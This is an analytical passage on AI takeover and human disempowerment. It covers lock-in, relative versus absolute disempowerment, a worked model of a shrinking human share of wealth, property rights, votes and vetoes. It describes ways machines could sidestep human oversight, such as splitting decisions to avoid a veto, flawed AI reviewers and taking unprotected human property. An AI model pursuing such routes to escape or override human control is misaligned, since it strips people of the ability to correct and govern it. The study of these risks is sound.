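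MacAskill thinks that countries could build AI systems to enforce treaties, and that the treaties could be temporary. Thomas Jefferson proposed in 1789 that every constitution should expire after 19 years, so that the dead wouldn't govern the living. An expiry date would limit the damage from a bad treaty, but rivals might spend the treaty's last years preparing to fight over the next one.

No single group should control the enforcers. In Shulman's version, inspection teams would include copies loyal to each party, and each member could raise the alarm independently. Regular resets would prevent inspectors from using what they learned against the country they inspected. Bostrom thinks a good singleton might also keep a variety of societies so that people could compare them. He thinks it could permit experiments too, because it could still intervene if one turned dangerous.

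These ideas are much less developed than the argument that lock-in is possible. MacAskill's sequel, *How to Make the Future Better*, only briefly describes what it calls potential actions.

The hardest part may be protecting the voters. A government that could design its citizens to support it could hold honest elections and always win. A revisable order would therefore need a rule against designing people to agree with it. MacAskill suspects that moral progress may depend on new generations growing up without too much pressure to share their elders' views.

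Such an order might not last a million years, even if nobody attacked it. If each generation had a 1 per cent chance of voting to abolish it, its chance of surviving 100 generations, or roughly 2,500 years, would be 37 per cent. People who abolished it knowingly and could still change their minds would have kept the control it was supposed to protect, although this calculation counts abolition as a failure.

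## How much influence people could keep in a world run by machines

If control passes to machines anyway, either because voters give it up or because no political order capable of keeping it ever forms, people could still affect the future. They might own much of the world's capital, have legal rights and votes, or keep a veto over a few decisions. The machines might care what people want, or people might have shaped the machines' values before losing control.

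In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Adam Bales asks what else would have to be true for people to lose power as a result of AI gaining it. AI could gain power without taking any from people. For example, if AI systems mined an asteroid that nobody else could reach, they would become richer without making people poorer.

### A smaller share, or less of everything

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich, and may get richer, while machines control a growing share of resources and decisions. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks prosperous. Machines might outbid them for land and energy, and suppliers might stop making things that only people use. Some pleasures would still be cheap, so people who couldn't afford a flat might still have unlimited entertainment.

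Kulveit and colleagues illustrate relative disempowerment with the Indigenous peoples of North America. Many Indigenous artists now produce more elaborate work and reach larger audiences than their ancestors could, but their cultures have little influence on the states around them. The example is more worrying because these peoples also lost most of their land, and a group with only a small share of power has little protection against such absolute losses.

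Bostrom distinguishes two ways that eudaemonic agents, his term for conscious beings with worthwhile pursuits, could be outcompeted. They could die out, or they could survive with a falling share of the world's wealth. A falling share is a kind of relative disempowerment. Dying out is the extreme case of absolute disempowerment, but people could lose nearly everything and still survive. Kulveit and colleagues mention cattle on an industrial farm, which live inside a system they neither understand nor influence. There are more than a billion cattle, so a large population doesn't show that a species is doing well.

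Bostrom thinks a falling share for eudaemonic agents would be a disaster even if nobody died, because their competitors would use up space, sunlight and matter that eudaemonic agents could have put to better use. Strict property rights would protect only what eudaemonic agents already owned, and more efficient competitors would reach most unclaimed territory first.

One reply is that a small share of a vast economy could be plenty. Bostrom's unconscious robots, whose work might leave conscious beings better off, partly support this. The reply may be right about how well people would live, but it doesn't address his complaint about what happens to everything else. That complaint depends on whether machine heirs would be worth having.

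### Owning capital

Suppose people own 99 per cent of the world's wealth, and machine-run enterprises own the other 1 per cent. Both earn 5 per cent a year. People spend 3 per cent of their wealth each year, so their wealth grows at 2 per cent. The enterprises reinvest everything and grow at 5 per cent. With continuous growth, the ratio of machine wealth to human wealth after t years is

M / H = (0.01 / 0.99) × e^(0.03t)

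The human share falls to half after about 153 years, when e^(0.03t) reaches 99. By then human wealth has grown about 21-fold. The last column of the table shows how much land human wealth could buy, assuming land prices rise as fast as total wealth.

| Years | Human share of wealth | Human wealth, compared with its start | Land it could buy, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 1 | 100% |
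| 50 | 96% | 2.7 times | 97% |
| 100 | 83% | 7.4 times | 84% |
| 153 | 50% | 21 times | 51% |
| 306 | 1% | 455 times | 1% |

If the human population stayed the same size, a family that spent $30,000 in the first year could spend nearly $14 million a year by year 306, but its wealth would buy only about a hundredth as much land as it did at the start. How much people can buy of something machines can make more of depends on how much wealth they have, but for anything in fixed supply, such as land, it depends on their share of total wealth. People who rent their homes could therefore go from relative to absolute disempowerment, even if nobody took anything from them. People who already owned their land would be safe as long as they never had to sell it.

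The human share can fall even if machines are no better at investing than people. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World Than The End Of Capitalism*, an essay on Scott Alexander's blog, describes an argument that equally good AI advisers would give everyone the same rate of return, so existing inequalities would freeze. In the example, everyone earns the same return, but the human share still falls because people spend and the enterprises don't. If the enterprises were also better investors and earned 7 per cent, the human share would fall to half in about 92 years.

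The remaining human wealth would probably belong to fewer and fewer people. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, draw on the economist Thomas Piketty, who argues that the rich save more and, more importantly, earn higher returns. Between 1980 and 2010, American universities with larger endowments tended to earn better returns, which Piketty attributes to better managers and a wider choice of investments. In his introduction to the essay, Patel says that the descendants of the most patient and sophisticated AI investors will probably end up controlling "all the galaxies". In a podcast with Trammell and Alex Imas, both economists, Patel discussed what would happen if some people or AI systems valued accumulating wealth for its own sake. In that case, people could keep their share only if they valued wealth the same way, and they would get little else out of being rich.

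The example assumes that the enterprises own themselves. Kulveit and colleagues suggest restricting AI ownership of assets, and if people owned every enterprise, all the wealth would count as human. But that wealth would be only nominal if shareholders couldn't make companies pay dividends or change their plans. A tax might work better, though somebody would have to make the machines pay it. If the tax moved 1 per cent of machine wealth to people each year, the human share would settle at a third.

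### Property that its owners can't defend

The arithmetic also depends on people keeping what they own. Few owners now defend their property themselves. An elderly widow, for example, keeps her house because the police and courts would act against anyone who took it, and because most people hope to be safe in their own homes when they are old. In a world run by machines, the police and courts might be machines too, and they would not need this protection for their own old age.

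Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) that owning capital would not keep people in charge by default, even if they started with all of it and the transition was peaceful. He compares people to the feudal aristocracy during the Industrial Revolution. English landowners began in a strong position but gradually lost much of their power to entrepreneurs who created new wealth.

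This example is discouraging about relative disempowerment but rather reassuring about absolute disempowerment, since many aristocratic families are still rich. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* notes that the aristocrats could in theory have tried to stop the Industrial Revolution to preserve their position, though hardly anyone now wishes they had. The commenter finds a gradual, peaceful loss of human power much less troubling if AI systems deserve control of the future as human children do.

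But the aristocrats lost power to other Englishmen, who mostly respected their property. The Cherokee were less fortunate. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land, but Georgia ignored the ruling, and in 1838 the US Army began driving most of the Cherokee from their homes. Thousands died. The Cherokee also had treaties and a written constitution, but nobody with an army was willing to enforce these or the ruling.

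Machines might respect human property for selfish reasons. If they traded with one another, they would need property law, and a machine that saw people being robbed might worry that it would be next. This would protect people only if machines saw human and machine property as the same kind of thing. Otherwise, machines could take human property without worrying much about their own, as white Georgians did when they took Cherokee farms.

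Bostrom, too, doubts that property rights would hold. The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, think competition from AI could make necessities unaffordable and leave people too weak to keep their property rights.

The technology analyst Ben Thompson doubts that AI with fantastic abilities would still be under human control and subject to the property laws of 2025. *Let them eat Nvidia chips* (2026) quotes him in support of the hopeful prediction that governments will redistribute wealth as AI advances, unless machines take over overnight. But the law could also change to people's disadvantage.

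### Rights and votes

Legal rights and votes don't depend on wealth, so they could protect people whose share of the economy had fallen almost to nothing. But somebody has to enforce those rights and carry out the results of those votes. Kulveit and colleagues describe a form of relative disempowerment in which elections continue, but politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. Sahoo similarly imagines representatives approving recommendations from systems that citizens can't understand.

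Voters could keep some influence in a world run by machines. If they vote out a government that closed hospitals and the next one reopens them, the vote has worked, even if machines ran the campaigns. The vote would fail if every party took its manifesto from the same AI adviser, which had already ruled out reopening the hospitals. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how far democratic procedures still affect outcomes. Votes that went against the machines' advice would show this most clearly.

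People could also lose the ability to use their legal rights. If AI systems wrote laws to suit other machines, a tenant might need an AI lawyer to find out whether her landlord could evict her, and she would have no way to check the answer. In the most extreme case Kulveit and colleagues consider, states treat human decisions as a security risk and remove people from government altogether, which would be absolute disempowerment even if the state kept everyone fed.

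### A veto over a few decisions

A veto can give people far more influence than their share of wealth alone would. Britain and France each produce only about 3 per cent of the world's output, but either can block most resolutions of the UN Security Council. With a veto, people who held 1 per cent of the world's wealth might be able to stop machines from changing the atmosphere.

A veto lasts only while others accept it. Britain's House of Lords, for example, could once legally block any law, and in 1909 it rejected the government's budget. When the government threatened in 1911 to have the king create hundreds of new lords, the existing lords voted to give up most of their veto.

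People could also keep a veto that had become meaningless. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, reviewers need enough information, skill and time to judge a proposal, and a practical way to refuse it. An organisation might have the authority to shut down an AI system but no acceptable way to run essential services without it. If reviewers ask a second AI system to explain a proposal, it may make the same mistake as the first because both use the same model. Machines might also avoid a veto on large decisions by splitting each one into many small ones.

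Sahoo would reserve some important decisions for human deliberation, even where machines would decide better, because people lose the ability to govern if they stop practising. Sahoo accepts that this would make government slower and less efficient. The precaution is still sensible, though a country with faster rivals might find it hard to maintain.

People with a veto could stop machines from clearing a forest but couldn't make them plant one. A veto is therefore better at preventing absolute losses than at stopping the human share from falling.

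### Relying on goodwill

If machines cared about people, people might live well without owning or enforcing anything. But they would have influence only if what they wanted sometimes changed what the machines did, as a dog influences its owner when the owner goes to the park because the dog wants to. A kind machine might ban alcohol and mountaineering to keep everyone healthy, without considering what anyone wanted.

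As machines grew richer, helping people would take a smaller share of their wealth. By year 306 of the ownership example, the machines could double human wealth by giving away about 1 per cent of their own. But Lo and Zhao's models show that selection could still remove helpful machines if their rivals used the same resources to copy themselves instead.

Bostrom's permanent alliances would be more dependable than goodwill because their members couldn't change sides. But a coalition would have a reason to bargain with people only while it needed their support, so people would have to make the deal before they lost their power.

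### Telling low influence from permanent loss

Kulveit and colleagues propose several measures of human influence. Statisticians could record AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital. Researchers could track how complicated laws become, as a rough sign of whether people can still understand them. These figures would measure people's current influence, but not their ability to recover any they had lost.

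*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a failure-mode analysis published in October 2026, treats these as separate questions. It writes H_agency for the influence people have at a given time, from 0 for none to 1 for strong influence. For the chance of avoiding permanent loss it uses

Q_agency = P(people keep or regain meaningful influence | F)

where F is a hazardous process, such as a gradual handover of government to machines, and the vertical bar means "given that F happens". Nobody has an agreed way to measure either quantity, but it's useful to keep them apart.

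Two hypothetical countries use machines to run their power stations. In one, machines make 95 per cent of the decisions, but human engineers take over for a week every year. In the other, people still make half of the decisions, but the last engineer who could restart the grid without AI has retired. People in the second country have more influence today, but probably less chance of getting it back if they lose it.

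Waiting to see whether people recover from a loss is a poor way to tell whether it is permanent. Suppose a loss has a 50 per cent chance of being permanent and that, if it isn't, people have a 2 per cent chance of recovering each year. After 50 years without a recovery, the probability that the loss is permanent would still be only about 73 per cent. The failure-mode analysis therefore requires anyone who claims that a loss is permanent to explain why no realistic way back remains.

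Sahoo offers one such explanation. Once people's capacity to govern falls below a certain threshold, rebuilding it would take years of spending, and officials would always find AI systems a better investment. This trap is plausible, but a country could decide to pay for the rebuilding anyway. The threshold is also an assumption of Sahoo's model, so nobody knows where it would be or whether it exists.

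A more practical approach is to test whether institutions can reverse their dependence on their AI systems before they need to. A court could decide cases without AI for a month, or a ministry could try replacing its main AI supplier. These exercises might be too reassuring, which is a general problem with local tests according to the failure-mode analysis. A hospital that switches off its AI systems for a day can send difficult cases to a nearby hospital, but it couldn't rely on that if every hospital switched off at once.

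The chance of recovering from a loss of influence can also fall as the world gets safer. Suppose there are ten equally likely ways to lose influence, eight recoverable and two permanent. New safeguards then prevent seven of the recoverable losses and one of the permanent ones. The chance of recovering from a loss drops from 80 to 50 per cent, even though the risk of a permanent loss has halved.

### Values that nobody can correct

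People could still influence a world run by machines by choosing the machines' goals, even if they later lost every means of correcting them. If engineers taught the first machines to protect forests, and their successors did so for ten thousand years, those engineers would have influenced the world for longer than any emperor has.

People would have influence but no control, and the result might not be what they intended. For example, if they told the machines to keep people safe, the machines might keep everyone indoors.

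Even values that machines follow correctly could go out of date, and this problem could get worse the longer those values stay in force. Sahoo worries that systems built around the values of 2026 might still enforce them in 2050, when people have changed their opinions and no longer have the institutions to object.

The most useful value to build into machines may therefore be a willingness to do what later generations of people ask. If that willingness lasted, people would keep some control as well as influence.

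When Benjamin Franklin died in 1790, he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, to be lent at 5 per cent interest to young tradesmen who had served an apprenticeship. He wanted the scheme to run for 200 years, and by 1990 the two funds together held more than $6 million. But apprenticeships had become rare in the nineteenth century, and the managers had to find other uses for the money. Franklin's gift stayed useful because living people could adapt his instructions. Machines might be able to adapt their makers' instructions just as well, but people would then be relying on the machines' judgement as well as their initial values.
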